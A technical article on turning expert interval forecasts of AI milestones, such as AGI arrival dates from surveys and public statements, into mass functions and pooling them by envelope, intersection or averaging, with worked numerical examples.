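# Pooling expert interval forecasts of AI milestones into belief functions and lower envelopes

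## Interval forecasts of AI milestones and the ideas used to represent them

An AI milestone is a level of ability or use that AI systems may one day reach, such as doing every kind of desk work better than skilled professionals. Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters predict when such milestones will arrive. Many give an interval forecast, which is a range of dates or probabilities, with or without a stated confidence, while others give a single year or probability. Pooling combines the forecasts of several experts into one summary, which can take the mathematical form of a belief function or a lower envelope. Both forms give each event a lower and an upper number instead of a single probability, and the gap between the two shows how much the experts' forecasts leave undecided.

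The mathematics dates from the late 1960s, but few people have applied it to forecasts about AI. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) applied it to estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe and wrote that he had not yet seen it used for that purpose. His question has only two possible answers, catastrophe or no catastrophe. The date of a milestone has many, so the calculations are longer, but the principle is the same.

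### What one pooled probability hides

Experts on advanced AI disagree by decades about when it will arrive. The philosopher Toby Ord's 2026 essay for Forethought, *Broad Timelines*, compares two forecasts. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Estimates of risk vary even more widely. Lohn cites a study in which a "concerned" group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.25 and a group of skeptics put it at 0.001.

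Single forecasters are often about as unsure as the group. Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent proponent of early dates, has a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. His most likely year is 2028, yet he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Ord concludes that lasting disagreement among well-informed people should leave everyone with a broad distribution over dates. He considers a mixture of three experts' distributions, meaning an average of their curves, a reasonable choice.

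A mixture produces a suitably wide curve but doesn't show why it is wide. In an invented example, two panels have two members each. On the first, one expert gives a 10% chance that a milestone arrives by 2035 and her colleague gives 90%. On the second, both members have no idea and say 50% when pressed for a number. The average is 50% in both cases, but a planner ought to treat the panels differently, because the first pair have conflicting arguments that someone could examine, whereas the second pair lack evidence. Belief functions and lower envelopes are attempts to preserve that difference in the calculation.

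### The forms in which ranges arrive

The loosest interval forecast is a span of years with no stated confidence. In August 2025 the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called "sometime between five and 20 years" a reasonable bet for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI with roughly human breadth of ability. He had earlier thought it would take 30 to 50 years, according to CNN's *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive* (2025). Counted from August 2025, his newer range runs from 2030 to 2045.

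Hinton's other remarks suggest that he meant to put well under 100% probability on his range of five to 20 years. In an interview carried by Technology Times, he gave the same range but would not rule out a year or two, or 100 years. In his 2024 Romanes Lecture, he put the probability that AI gets smarter than people within 20 years at 0.5, as Analytics India Magazine reported. If he had been 90% confident in the range, that probability would have been at least 0.9. He may have changed his mind between these occasions, and he has done so since. By November 2026, his range for AI more intelligent than humans was three to ten years, or about 2029 to 2036, according to a report in the Hindi-language newspaper Amar Ujala (2026).

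Ranges given in years from the date of a statement can also be transcribed incorrectly. PauseAI's *Timelines to AGI*, a list by a campaign group, gives Hinton's range as 2028 to 2053. Five to 20 years from 2023 would end in 2043, so either the list uses a different statement or someone made a ten-year error. An analyst first needs the original wording and its date.

A stated confidence specifies how much probability lies inside an interval. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, put human-level AI at "5 to 20 years with 90% confidence", which is 2028 to 2043 (*Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*). He did not say how the remaining 10% divides between earlier and later dates. Kokotajlo's 80% interval, by contrast, runs from his 10th to his 90th percentile, which puts 10% on each side.

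In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio assigned 95% to the same five to 20 years for superhuman intelligence. If superhuman AI within 20 years presupposes human-level AI within 20 years, the latter has a probability of at least 0.95. Only 0.90 of that falls between the fifth year and the 20th, so the two statements, taken literally, imply a probability of at least 0.05 for human-level AI before the fifth year. Bengio did not spell this out, and two round numbers may not support such precision, although the earlier quotation also includes the question of what would follow if it were just a few years. By January 2026, according to Business Today's *Human-Level AI In Just 5 Years* (2026), he described a spectrum without giving a probability, from AI that performs most human tasks within five years to slower progress if the technology meets unseen limits.

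Some experts express confidence in words. A month after his first statement, Amodei said "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and "almost certainly no later than 2030". These phrases give two ranges, one inside the other, but the analyst rather than Amodei chooses whether "almost certainly" means 0.95 or 0.99.

Other forecasters fix the date and let the probability vary. Hinton said in 2024 that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within three decades, as the Guardian reported in *'Godfather of AI' shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity*. Extinction is a risk rather than a milestone, but milestone forecasts can take the same form. A poll in Bengio's FAQ, for example, asks how likely it is that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost a midsize company can afford. Respondents give a probability or a distribution over that probability.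 A range, unlike a distribution, doesn't rank the values within it, so somebody who says "10% to 20%" has not said that 15% is likelier than 11%.

The most informative common form of forecast is a set of quantiles, the dates by which an expert's cumulative probability reaches given levels. Large panels usually collect quantiles, and the best recent figures come from one such panel.

### Current forecasts and their conditions

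*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between 20 April and 11 May 2026 with its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The forecast event is that more than half of the panelists agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% probability of happening before 2100. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% probability by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

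Using the three quantiles without their condition leaves out the possibility that AGI does not arrive this century. Multiplying their probabilities by 0.8 gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with 20% left for the rest of the century and 20% for no agreement before 2100. These products are approximate because the medians may come from different experts. Even so, the date by which the experts jointly give AGI even odds lies somewhere between 2050 and 2065, not at 2050.

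The same survey asked about a nearer milestone, AI systems completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The evaluation group METR measures task length by the time a skilled human would need. The median expert gave a 50% chance of reaching this milestone by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. The median expert also expected the record to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a model that reached three hours and six minutes. Most of the rise the median expert had expected over the rest of the year came within three weeks. One question cannot show that the panel's long-range dates are too late, but it is a reason to treat them with caution.

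Older answers from a much larger group show how much the wording of a question affects forecasts. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed thousands of AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare the survey's two main questions in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. The median year for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. For the full automation of labour, which the reviewers interpret as also requiring deployment in the economy, the median was 2116, down from 2164. The two medians from the 2023 survey are therefore 69 years apart. Framing the question differently under the same definition moved estimates by another 10 to 15 years.

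The reviewers also stress that definitions account for only part of the disagreement, since people with similar training and the same data still reach very different conclusions. Amodei's "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" and Erdil's full automation of remote work are separate milestones, so one cannot pool unadjusted forecasts of the two and treat the gap between them as conflict. Even a careful definition leaves some vagueness. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers may not be able to say when they entered it, but they know when they are above it. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel vote is one way to assign a date to such an event.

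### Frames, masses, and a lower and an upper number

The formal work starts with a frame, a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes. For a milestone, the outcomes are periods in which it may arrive, and the list must include "never" or an entry that covers it. An event is any set of these outcomes. For example, "by the end of 2040" is the set of all periods up to and including that year.

An ordinary probability distribution spreads a total weight of one over the single outcomes. A mass function m spreads the same total over sets of outcomes. Mass on a set means that the evidence points to the set as a whole and does not favour any part of it. Couso (2025), in *Random Sets and Random Fuzzy Sets*, gives the standard formulas. The empty set receives zero mass and all masses sum to one:

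m(∅) = 0 and Σ m(A) = 1, summing over all sets A in the frame.

The belief in an event A is the total mass on sets that lie wholly inside it. Its plausibility is the total mass on sets that overlap it:

Bel(A) = Σ m(B), over all B with B ⊆ A

Pl(A) = Σ m(B), over all B with B ∩ A ≠ ∅

The plausibility of A equals one minus the belief in its complement, Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A), because a set does not overlap A exactly when it lies entirely within the complement.

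Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which somebody has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The frame is {star, no star}, and each side has a 1/6 chance of coming up. The starred side puts 1/6 on {star}, the two blank sides put 2/6 on {no star}, and the three hidden sides put 3/6 on the whole frame, since each of them might be either. Belief in a star is therefore 1/6, and plausibility is 1/6 + 3/6 = 4/6. The difference of 3/6 reflects ignorance about the hidden sides and would vanish if someone looked at them. A person who has to name a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star, but that assumes the hidden sides resemble the visible ones.

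In the original theory, masses come from an ordinary random draw, here of a side of the die, and a rule Γ that links each result to a set of possible answers. The mass of a set A is the probability that the draw leads to A, or m(A) = P(Γ = A). Couso warns that a set can mean two things. {Spanish, Portuguese, Italian} may list the languages that one person speaks or the candidates for a person's single nationality. An interval forecast is of the second kind, because "five to 20 years" gives the possible values of a single arrival date that the expert does not know exactly.

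The other half of the vocabulary starts from probability distributions. A credal set is a set of distributions all of which count as admissible. A belief function has one of its own, the set of all distributions that respect its lower numbers:

M = {P : P(A) ≥ Bel(A) for every event A}

The lower envelope of a set of distributions gives each event the smallest probability that any member assigns to it, L(A) = min P(A) over all P in the set. For M, the lower envelope is Bel and the upper envelope is Pl. In the die example, the three hidden sides can have zero, one, two or three stars, so the chance of a star is 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6. The credal set also includes every value in between, but the lower and upper probabilities are still 1/6 and 4/6.

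In a small example, the frame has four outcomes for when a milestone is reached: by the end of 2030, 2031–2040, 2041–2060, and after 2060 or never. A hypothetical expert assigns mass 0.1 to the first outcome alone, 0.6 to the pair {2031–2040, 2041–2060}, and 0.3 to the whole frame.

| Event | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival by the end of 2030 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Arrival by the end of 2040 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
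| Arrival from 2031 to 2060 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Arrival by the end of 2060 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| After 2060 or never | 0 | 0.3 |

The 0.6 adds nothing to the belief in arrival by 2040, because the pair extends beyond that year, but all of it counts towards the plausibility. A distribution that attains the lowest value for "by the end of 2040" must put all 0.6 in 2041–2060, while attaining the lowest value for 2041–2060, which is zero, requires putting none of it there. No single distribution attains all the minima, which is why a lower envelope is not itself a probability distribution. Every set of distributions has a lower envelope, even a set of just three experts' curves, but only some lower envelopes are belief functions.

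These terms make Lohn's point about the 250-fold gap exact. He describes each expert by a triplet of masses on catastrophe, no catastrophe, and the whole frame (ignorance). He gets a single probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two, which gives 1/3 for the die. A probability of 0.25 can then stand for [0.25, 0.75, 0], an expert with no ignorance, or for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], an expert with hardly any evidence either way. The plausibility of catastrophe is 0.25 for the first expert and 0.997 for the second.

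The skeptics and the concerned group might even assign the same belief to catastrophe. The triplets [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] both assign it 0.0005, but they yield probabilities of 0.001 and 0.25. The groups would then disagree about the case against catastrophe and how much is unknown, but not about the case for it. Lohn offers this only as a mathematical possibility, and he thinks the groups' stated reasons point to a real difference in belief. No one can tell which triplet lies behind a probability of 0.25 without asking the experts a further question.

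### Two readings of a belief function

Arthur Dempster introduced the construction with sets in a 1967 paper on upper and lower probabilities, as part of an alternative to Bayesian statistics. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976), Glenn Shafer developed it into a general account of how strongly evidence supports a claim. Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) instead takes lower probabilities as the basic notion, and belief functions are one special class of them.

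The traditions can produce the same numbers but interpret them differently. *Constructing Belief Functions from Sample Data Using Multinomial Confidence Regions* (Denœux, 2006) gives an example in which someone has seen N successes in n trials and wants to predict the next outcome. Dempster's method puts mass N/(n + 1) on success, (n − N)/(n + 1) on failure and 1/(n + 1) on the whole frame. With three successes in nine trials, these masses are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Walley's method computes a prediction from each prior distribution in a family and keeps the lowest probability for each event. With the method's usual parameter set to one, the result is again 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1.

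In Walley's approach, the 0.3 is a lower bound on the probability of success. Some admissible distributions give success a higher probability, but none gives it a lower one, so assigning it 0.25 contradicts the model. Philippe Smets rejected this reading for belief functions. In his transferable belief model, a degree of belief measures how strongly the evidence supports a claim and need not be a bound on an unknown probability, so one person's belief of 0.3 and another's probability of 0.25 measure different things.

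In Lohn's courtroom example of support, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a suspect. The jury gains a belief of 0.8 in his guilt and none in his innocence, because an unreliable witness gives no information. The plausibility of guilt is therefore 1. With one witness, support is hard to distinguish from a lower bound on probability, and Lohn himself describes the 0.8 as a figure that the probability of guilt exceeds. The difference becomes clear when a second witness accuses somebody else. Lohn warns that after combining conflicting sources, belief and plausibility may no longer bound any probability.

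The choice directly affects pooling. Denœux notes that viewing a belief function as the lower envelope of a family of distributions is incompatible with Dempster's rule, the best-known method for combining belief functions from independent sources. An analyst who uses that rule therefore has to interpret belief functions as measures of support, and cannot claim that the pooled numbers bracket a probability.

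Denœux looks for a middle ground by keeping Smets's reading but requiring the belief function to lie below the true long-run frequencies in at least a chosen share of repeated samples, say 95%. This requirement suits repeatable experiments such as drawing from an urn. The arrival of AGI cannot be sampled repeatedly, so for milestones the link to frequencies would have to come from an expert's record on many different questions.

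For forecasts given as quantiles, a lower bound on probability seems the more natural reading to start from. An expert who says 25% by 2039 has stated a probability, and a bound keeps that meaning. Hinton's range of five to 20 years is less clear because he attached no probability to it. He may have meant something closer to saying that the evidence supports a date somewhere in that range. Anyone who pools his range with the panel's quantiles has to decide on one reading for both before choosing a pooling rule.

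## Turning one expert's interval into a mass function

Hinton's range has no stated confidence level, but even a forecast with one can be ambiguous. Suppose an expert is "80% confident it arrives in 2028–2034". The frame for her forecast needs only three outcomes: before 2028, from 2028 to 2034, and after 2034 or never. Several mass functions on this frame fit her words, and they give different chances of arrival by 2034.

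### What "80% confident" can mean

She may mean that her evidence supports the range to degree 0.8 and that, if the evidence is no good, she has no idea about the date. In that case 0.8 goes to {2028–2034} and 0.2 to the whole frame. A mass function that puts some mass on one set and the rest on the frame is called a simple support function. In *Practical Uses of Belief Functions*, Smets (2013) constructs one by giving mass 1 to the set of possibilities a source asserts, then moving part of that mass to the frame because the source may be unreliable. Lohn's 80% reliable witness is another example. Arrival by the end of 2034 has a belief of 0.8, because the range lies wholly inside that event, and a plausibility of 1, because no mass is on a set wholly outside it.

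Many forecasters instead mean a central interval, running from their 10th to their 90th percentile, as Kokotajlo's does. The masses are then 0.1 on arrival before 2028, 0.8 on arrival from 2028 to 2034, and 0.1 on arrival after 2034 or never. The belief and plausibility of arrival by 2034 are both 0.9.

The hypothetical expert may also do as Bengio did and give the range exactly an 80% chance of being right, without saying how the other 20% is split between the two sides. The remaining mass of 0.2 then goes to the set {before 2028, after 2034 or never} as a whole.

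The table gives belief and plausibility under each reading, or a single number where the two are equal. The 2030 row requires splitting the middle period in two.

| Event | Simple support | Undivided remainder | Central interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2028 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.1 |
| By the end of 2030 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| From 2028 to 2034 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| By the end of 2034 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.9 |
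| After 2034 or never | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.1 |

The analyst can usually settle how to assign the missing 20% by asking the expert, "What probability do you give to arrival after 2034 or never?" If she answers 10%, she meant a central interval. If she answers 15%, the masses are just as precise but uneven, with 0.05 before 2028. If she can't answer, the analyst has to ask what the 20% represents. It may be the chance that the range is wrong, in which case the mass belongs to the set of two outcomes outside it, "before 2028" and "after 2034 or never". Or it may be the chance that her reasons are worthless, in which case the mass belongs to the whole frame, because the date could still fall inside the range by luck.

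When an interval comes from a newspaper quotation, the analyst can't ask the expert what she meant. Simple support is the safer default in that case, because its bounds contain those of both other readings for every event. Smets mentions a principle of minimal commitment, under which no set receives more support than necessary, and this is another reason to use simple support. But simple support is also vaguer. If the expert did mean a central interval, it discards the 10% chance she gave to arrival before 2028.

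### Ranges without a confidence level

The analyst must also choose the weight for Hinton's "five to 20 years." Putting mass 1 on 2030–2045 would make arrival in those years certain, which contradicts his other remarks, and putting it on the whole frame would discard the forecast. A reasonable compromise is a simple support function that puts an unspecified weight s on the range, with results computed for several values of s.

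An expert's other statements can narrow the choice of s. In 2024, Hinton gave a probability of 0.5 for arrival within 20 years, which caps s at about 0.5 if he had the same milestone in mind a year later and had not changed his view.

The analyst can treat verbal confidence similarly after assigning it a number. If "almost certainly" means 0.95, then Amodei's "almost certainly no later than 2030" gives a mass of 0.95 on the set of dates up to 2030 and 0.05 on the frame. His "possibly by 2026 or 2027" adds nothing, because arrival by 2027 already has a plausibility of 1.

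### A range of probabilities for one date

Other experts fix the date and give a range of probabilities. Suppose someone puts 20% to 40% on arrival by the end of 2035. The frame has two outcomes, and the masses come straight from the two ends of the range:

m({by 2035}) = 0.2

m({later or never}) = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6

m(frame) = 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2

With only two outcomes, every such range gives three non-negative masses that sum to one, so it always defines a belief function. Hinton's range of 10% to 20% for human extinction within three decades gives a mass of 0.1 to extinction, 0.8 to no extinction and 0.1 to the set containing both outcomes.

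*Computable Randomness is Inherently Imprecise* (2017) interprets ranges of this kind as betting commitments. For a ticket that pays 1 if the milestone arrives by 2035, the expert commits to buying at any price below 0.2 and selling at any price above 0.4, and makes no commitment between those prices. This fits the reading of belief as a lower bound on probability, and it lets the analyst ask the expert about buying and selling prices.

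To use this forecast alongside ranges of dates, the analyst must transfer it to a frame with more periods. Cuzzolin (2024), in *Reasoning with random sets*, requires each coarse outcome to correspond to a non-empty set of finer ones, and these sets must cover the finer frame without overlapping. If the finer periods are up to 2030, 2031–2035, 2036–2050, and after 2050 or never, the 0.2 for arrival by 2035 goes to the first two periods together and the 0.6 to the last two together. The conversion adds no information about 2030, which the expert never mentioned, so arrival by then has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.4.

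### Quantiles as masses

When an expert gives quantiles, the mass on the interval between two consecutive dates is the difference between their cumulative probabilities.

The AI Impacts survey of 2023 provides an example with real numbers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers in October 2023 when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They call this high-level machine intelligence and told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Half of the respondents had to say in how many years it would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tabulates the raw answers, and the medians are 5, 20 and 50 years. The masses are:

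- 0.1 on the first 5 years, to 2028
- 0.4 on years 5 to 20, from 2028 to 2043
- 0.4 on years 20 to 50, from 2043 to 2073
- 0.1 on after 50 years or never

Arrival within ten years has a belief of 0.1, from the first span alone, and a plausibility of 0.5, from the first two spans together. Belief and plausibility coincide at 5, 20 and 50 years, the dates in the answers, so all the imprecision lies between those dates.

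These three medians are a worked example and don't represent any one person's opinion, since each is the median answer to a separate question and the three may come from different people. Respondents also differed widely, as Adamczewski's band of individual curves shows. The middle 70% of answers to the 50% question ran from 7 to 50 years. The numbers are also three years old. A later wave of the survey, with answers from December 2024, was published only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the 1,580 respondents in that wave put the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence at 2042, five years earlier than in 2023.

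Raw quantiles also need checking before subtraction. In the 2023 survey, 196 participants gave lower probabilities for later dates than for earlier ones. Subtracting these would produce a negative mass, which a mass function cannot have. Grace and colleagues removed these answers and corrected others, such as "2033" from someone who evidently meant ten years.

For continuous dates, *Epistemic Wrapping for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) defines mass over closed intervals instead of over every possible set. Even for a timeline of only six periods, this restriction reduces the number of sets to consider from 63 non-empty sets to 21 unbroken runs. Quantiles fit this scheme, but Bengio's leftover 10% doesn't, because it lies on both sides of his range.

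### Where "never" goes

The last 0.1 in the survey example covers both late arrival and no arrival, because a 90% quantile doesn't separate them. Some respondents separated them by writing "never" or "infinity" when asked for the year in which the probability would reach a given level. Grace and colleagues entered these answers as 100,000,000 years and found that the exact figure made no difference to their analysis. It would, however, change a direct average of the years. The mean answer for a 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50.

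A mass function can represent an answer of "never" directly. Suppose a respondent gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving within ten years and 50% within 40 years, and says the probability never reaches 90%. Then the probability that the milestone never arrives is at least 0.1. The masses are 0.1 on the first ten years, 0.4 on years 10 to 40, 0.4 on {after 40 years, never} and 0.1 on {never} alone. Belief in "never" is 0.1 and its plausibility is 0.5.

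Conditional quantiles, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's for AGI, need the multiplication described earlier before the subtraction.

### What a smooth curve adds

Survey analysts usually fit a smooth cumulative curve to each respondent's three points. Grace and colleagues used gamma distributions, which have two adjustable parameters, and averaged the results. A gamma curve fitted to the medians of 5, 20 and 50 years puts the chance of arrival within ten years at about 0.24. A straight line between the first two points gives 0.23. Both numbers lie between the belief of 0.1 and the plausibility of 0.5, but the answers are consistent with any value in that range. Someone who expects a breakthrough in about 15 years and very little before then could give the same three quantiles and still put the chance of arrival within ten years barely above 0.1.

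A fitted curve can also contradict a respondent's actual answers. Adamczewski points out that a gamma curve can match two points exactly but not, in general, three. When the fit is poor, the survey's fitting method tends to match two of the points and fit the 10% or the 90% point badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777. Most fits were acceptable, however, and using curves that pass through every point hardly changed the survey's aggregate. The distortion matters mainly to an analyst who wants to represent particular experts faithfully.

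Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) surveyed machine learning researchers in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress*. They note that fitting a gamma curve also assumes the event will happen at some point, because the curve always reaches 100% eventually. They suspect that this is partly why their pooled curve rose so steeply. They still prefer curves to separate points because a curve gives a probability for every date, so a forecaster doesn't look badly wrong merely because the event came a week after the date in the question.

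Interval masses provide a way to combine respondents who named years with respondents who named probabilities. Adamczewski sees no way to do this without fitting curves, and gives that as another reason for fitting them. If the analyst cuts the timeline at 5, 10, 20, 40 and 50 years, both kinds of answer from the 2023 survey have mass functions on the same frame, but comparing them exposes a problem.

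### Fixed years against fixed probabilities

Half of the sample named years for set probabilities (the fixed-probabilities framing). The other half gave the probability of high-level machine intelligence within 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years framing). Grace and colleagues used 50 years in their other questions but kept 40 here because an earlier survey had introduced it by mistake. The median probabilities were 10%, 30% and 50%, which give masses of 0.1 on the first 10 years, 0.2 on years 10 to 20, 0.2 on years 20 to 40, and 0.5 on after 40 years or never.

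| Arrival within | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 |
| 10 years | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 years | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 40 years | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 50 years | 0.9 | 0.5 to 1 |

At 20 years the two framings give single numbers instead of intervals with any width, 0.5 and 0.3, so no probability distribution can satisfy both. The two columns are compatible at the other dates, but at 5, 10 and 40 years their intervals share only an endpoint.

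This kind of compatibility can be an accident of the dates the survey used. For the full automation of labour, the medians were 40, 70 and 100 years in one framing and 0%, 2% and 10% at 10, 20 and 50 years in the other. A single distribution can satisfy all six numbers, but only if it assigns no probability to the years between 40 and 50. The framings do not meaningfully agree, and they avoid contradiction only because no date appears in both.

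Since Grace and colleagues assigned the framings at random, the gap comes from the questions, not from differences between respondents. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, found the same effect in every prediction question. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found that fixed probabilities shortened timelines by 57%. In the 2023 aggregate forecast, high-level machine intelligence reached a 50% chance after 17 years with fixed probabilities and after 34 years with fixed years. No one knows which framing is more accurate, and the 2016 and 2023 analyses gave them equal weight.

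A forum post, *Imprecise Probability I*, offers a possible explanation in which the gap is not a mistake. In it, each forecaster holds a credal set. When asked when the chance will be 10%, she names the first year in which any of her distributions reaches 10%, so her answers trace the upper envelope. When asked for the chance within 20 years, she gives the lowest probability that any of her distributions assigns, so these answers trace the lower envelope. The interval from 0.3 to 0.5 at 20 years would then accurately represent her uncertainty.

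The medians are consistent with the proposal, since the fixed-years number never has to exceed the fixed-probabilities one. This is weak support, because anything that made fixed-years answers later would produce the same pattern. Respondents might, for instance, be drawn towards the numbers in the question. The post also quotes an observation that counts against its account. People asked only for the 10% date give a different answer from people asked for the 10%, 50% and 90% dates together, but the event and the credal set are the same in both cases, so the envelopes should be too. The proposal also doesn't explain why a question about years should elicit the upper envelope. A cautious person asked for the 90% date might well name the year by which all her distributions have reached 90%, which would trace the lower envelope.

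A direct test is to ask the fixed-years group for the chance that the milestone does *not* arrive within 20 years. If people report lower probabilities, as the forum's account holds, the median answer should be about 50%, and the medians for arrival and non-arrival should add up to only 80%. If the median answer is 70%, the original 30% was an ordinary probability. The 2023 survey can't settle this, and none of its participants answered in both framings. Until someone runs this test, an analyst should treat the two framings as separate sources that disagree, not as the two ends of one expert's interval.

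### Discounting an unreliable source

So far the masses take the expert at her word. Discounting weakens them to allow for doubt about her reliability. If r is the degree of belief that she is reliable, from 0 to 1, then *Evidence combination for a large number of sources* (2017) gives the new masses as:

m′(A) = r · m(A), for every set A other than the frame

m′(frame) = 1 − r + r · m(frame)

*Discounting and Combination Operations in Evidential Reasoning* (2013) shows that discounting multiplies belief in every event short of the whole frame by r and raises plausibility from Pl(A) to 1 − r + r · Pl(A). The first of these papers uses α for the share of mass that stays with the expert, while the second uses it for the share that leaves, so copying a value from one into the other can discount a trusted expert's forecast almost entirely.

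With r = 0.8, the fixed-probabilities masses of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 become 0.08, 0.32, 0.32 and 0.08, and the remaining 0.2 goes to the frame. The bounds on the probability of arrival within ten years widen from 0.1 and 0.5 to 0.08 and 0.6. The probability of arrival within 20 years, which was exactly 0.5, is now between 0.4 and 0.6.

The same discount turns the fixed-years 0.3 at 20 years into a range from 0.24 to 0.44, which overlaps the range from 0.4 to 0.6. Any common reliability up to about 0.83 removes the contradiction at 20 years, but the theory doesn't allow the analyst to choose a reliability for that reason. *A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions* (2013) cites Shafer's requirement that the analyst assess reliability as if she had not seen the evidence the source supplied. Even small discounts can change the result greatly. In the paper's example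 of two conflicting experts, discounts of 1% and 2% reduce the combined support for one hypothesis from 100% to slightly more than 1%.

A reliability figure therefore has to come from somewhere else. *Evidence combination for a large number of sources* mentions confusion matrices, which tabulate a source's past claims against what turned out to be true. It also describes a method that marks down sources for conflicting with the others. That method is hard to reconcile with Shafer's requirement, and on AI timelines it would penalise experts who disagree with the rest, even if they are right. It is also common to set the figure by judgement alone. *Threat assessment of a possible Vehicle-Born Improvised Explosive Device using DSmT* (2010) uses factors of 0.9, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25, chosen only to reflect good or low confidence in each source.

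A single reliability value may also be too crude. *Deep evidential fusion with uncertainty quantification and contextual discounting* (2023) describes a form of discounting in which reliability depends on the true answer. Someone inside a leading laboratory might be a good guide if the milestone is two years away, because she would see it coming, but a poor one if it is 30 years away. The analyst could estimate short-range reliability from past forecasts that have come due, to the extent that experts' calibration carries over from one question to the next. Few such forecasts exist for the 30-year case, so the analyst has to choose a reliability by judgement and try several values.

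## Pooling by envelope, intersection or average

Three invented experts, Ana, Ben and Chloe, forecast the same milestone. Ana's range is 2028–2034, Ben's is 2030–2045 and Chloe's is 2040–2080. The analyst turns each forecast into a simple support function that puts a mass of 0.8 on the range and 0.2 on the whole frame. A planner wants to know how likely the milestone is to arrive by the end of 2034.

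Ana's forecast matches the simple support example in the previous section, so she again gives that event a belief of 0.8 and a plausibility of 1. Ben's range starts before the end of 2034 but runs past it, so his belief is 0 and his plausibility is 1. His forecast therefore provides no information about the event. Chloe's range starts after 2034, so only the 0.2 mass on the whole frame overlaps the event, and she gives it a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.2.

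The envelope rule takes the lowest belief and the highest plausibility that any expert gives. The intersection rule keeps only the probability distributions that satisfy every expert's bounds. Averaging takes the mean of the masses that the experts assign to each set. The table has no column for the intersection because no distribution satisfies all three experts' bounds.

| Arrival | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Envelope | Average |
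|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2034 | 0.8 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 1 | 0.27 to 0.73 |
| By the end of 2045 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.53 to 1 |
| By the end of 2080 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 |

### The envelope

The envelope suits an analyst who thinks that at least one expert's bounds are right but can't tell whose. Corsato, Pelessoni and Vicig (2019), in *Nearly-Linear Uncertainty Measures*, describe it as the prudent evaluation when the true probability could be any member of a set, whose members may come from different experts. *Combination of Upper and Lower Probabilities* (2013) treats the envelope as a logical "or" and the intersection as an "and", and permits either only when all the sets of probabilities refer to the same context. For milestones, this requires at least that the experts forecast the same thing.

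For Ana, Ben and Chloe, the envelope gives a lowest belief of 1 to the whole frame, 0.8 to any other event that contains all three ranges, and 0 to the remaining events. A single expert with 0.8 on 2028–2080 and 0.2 on the frame would give the same numbers, so the envelope is a belief function here, although envelopes in general need not be.

A single dissenter can make the envelope useless for the planner's question. If 99 experts agreed with Ana and only Chloe disagreed, the bounds for arrival by 2034 would still be 0 and 1. Adding experts can widen the envelope but never narrow it. Nau (1999), in *The Aggregation of Imprecise Probabilities*, objects that such a rule reflects only the least informative opinions, and that a larger panel should at least have a chance of giving a more precise answer.

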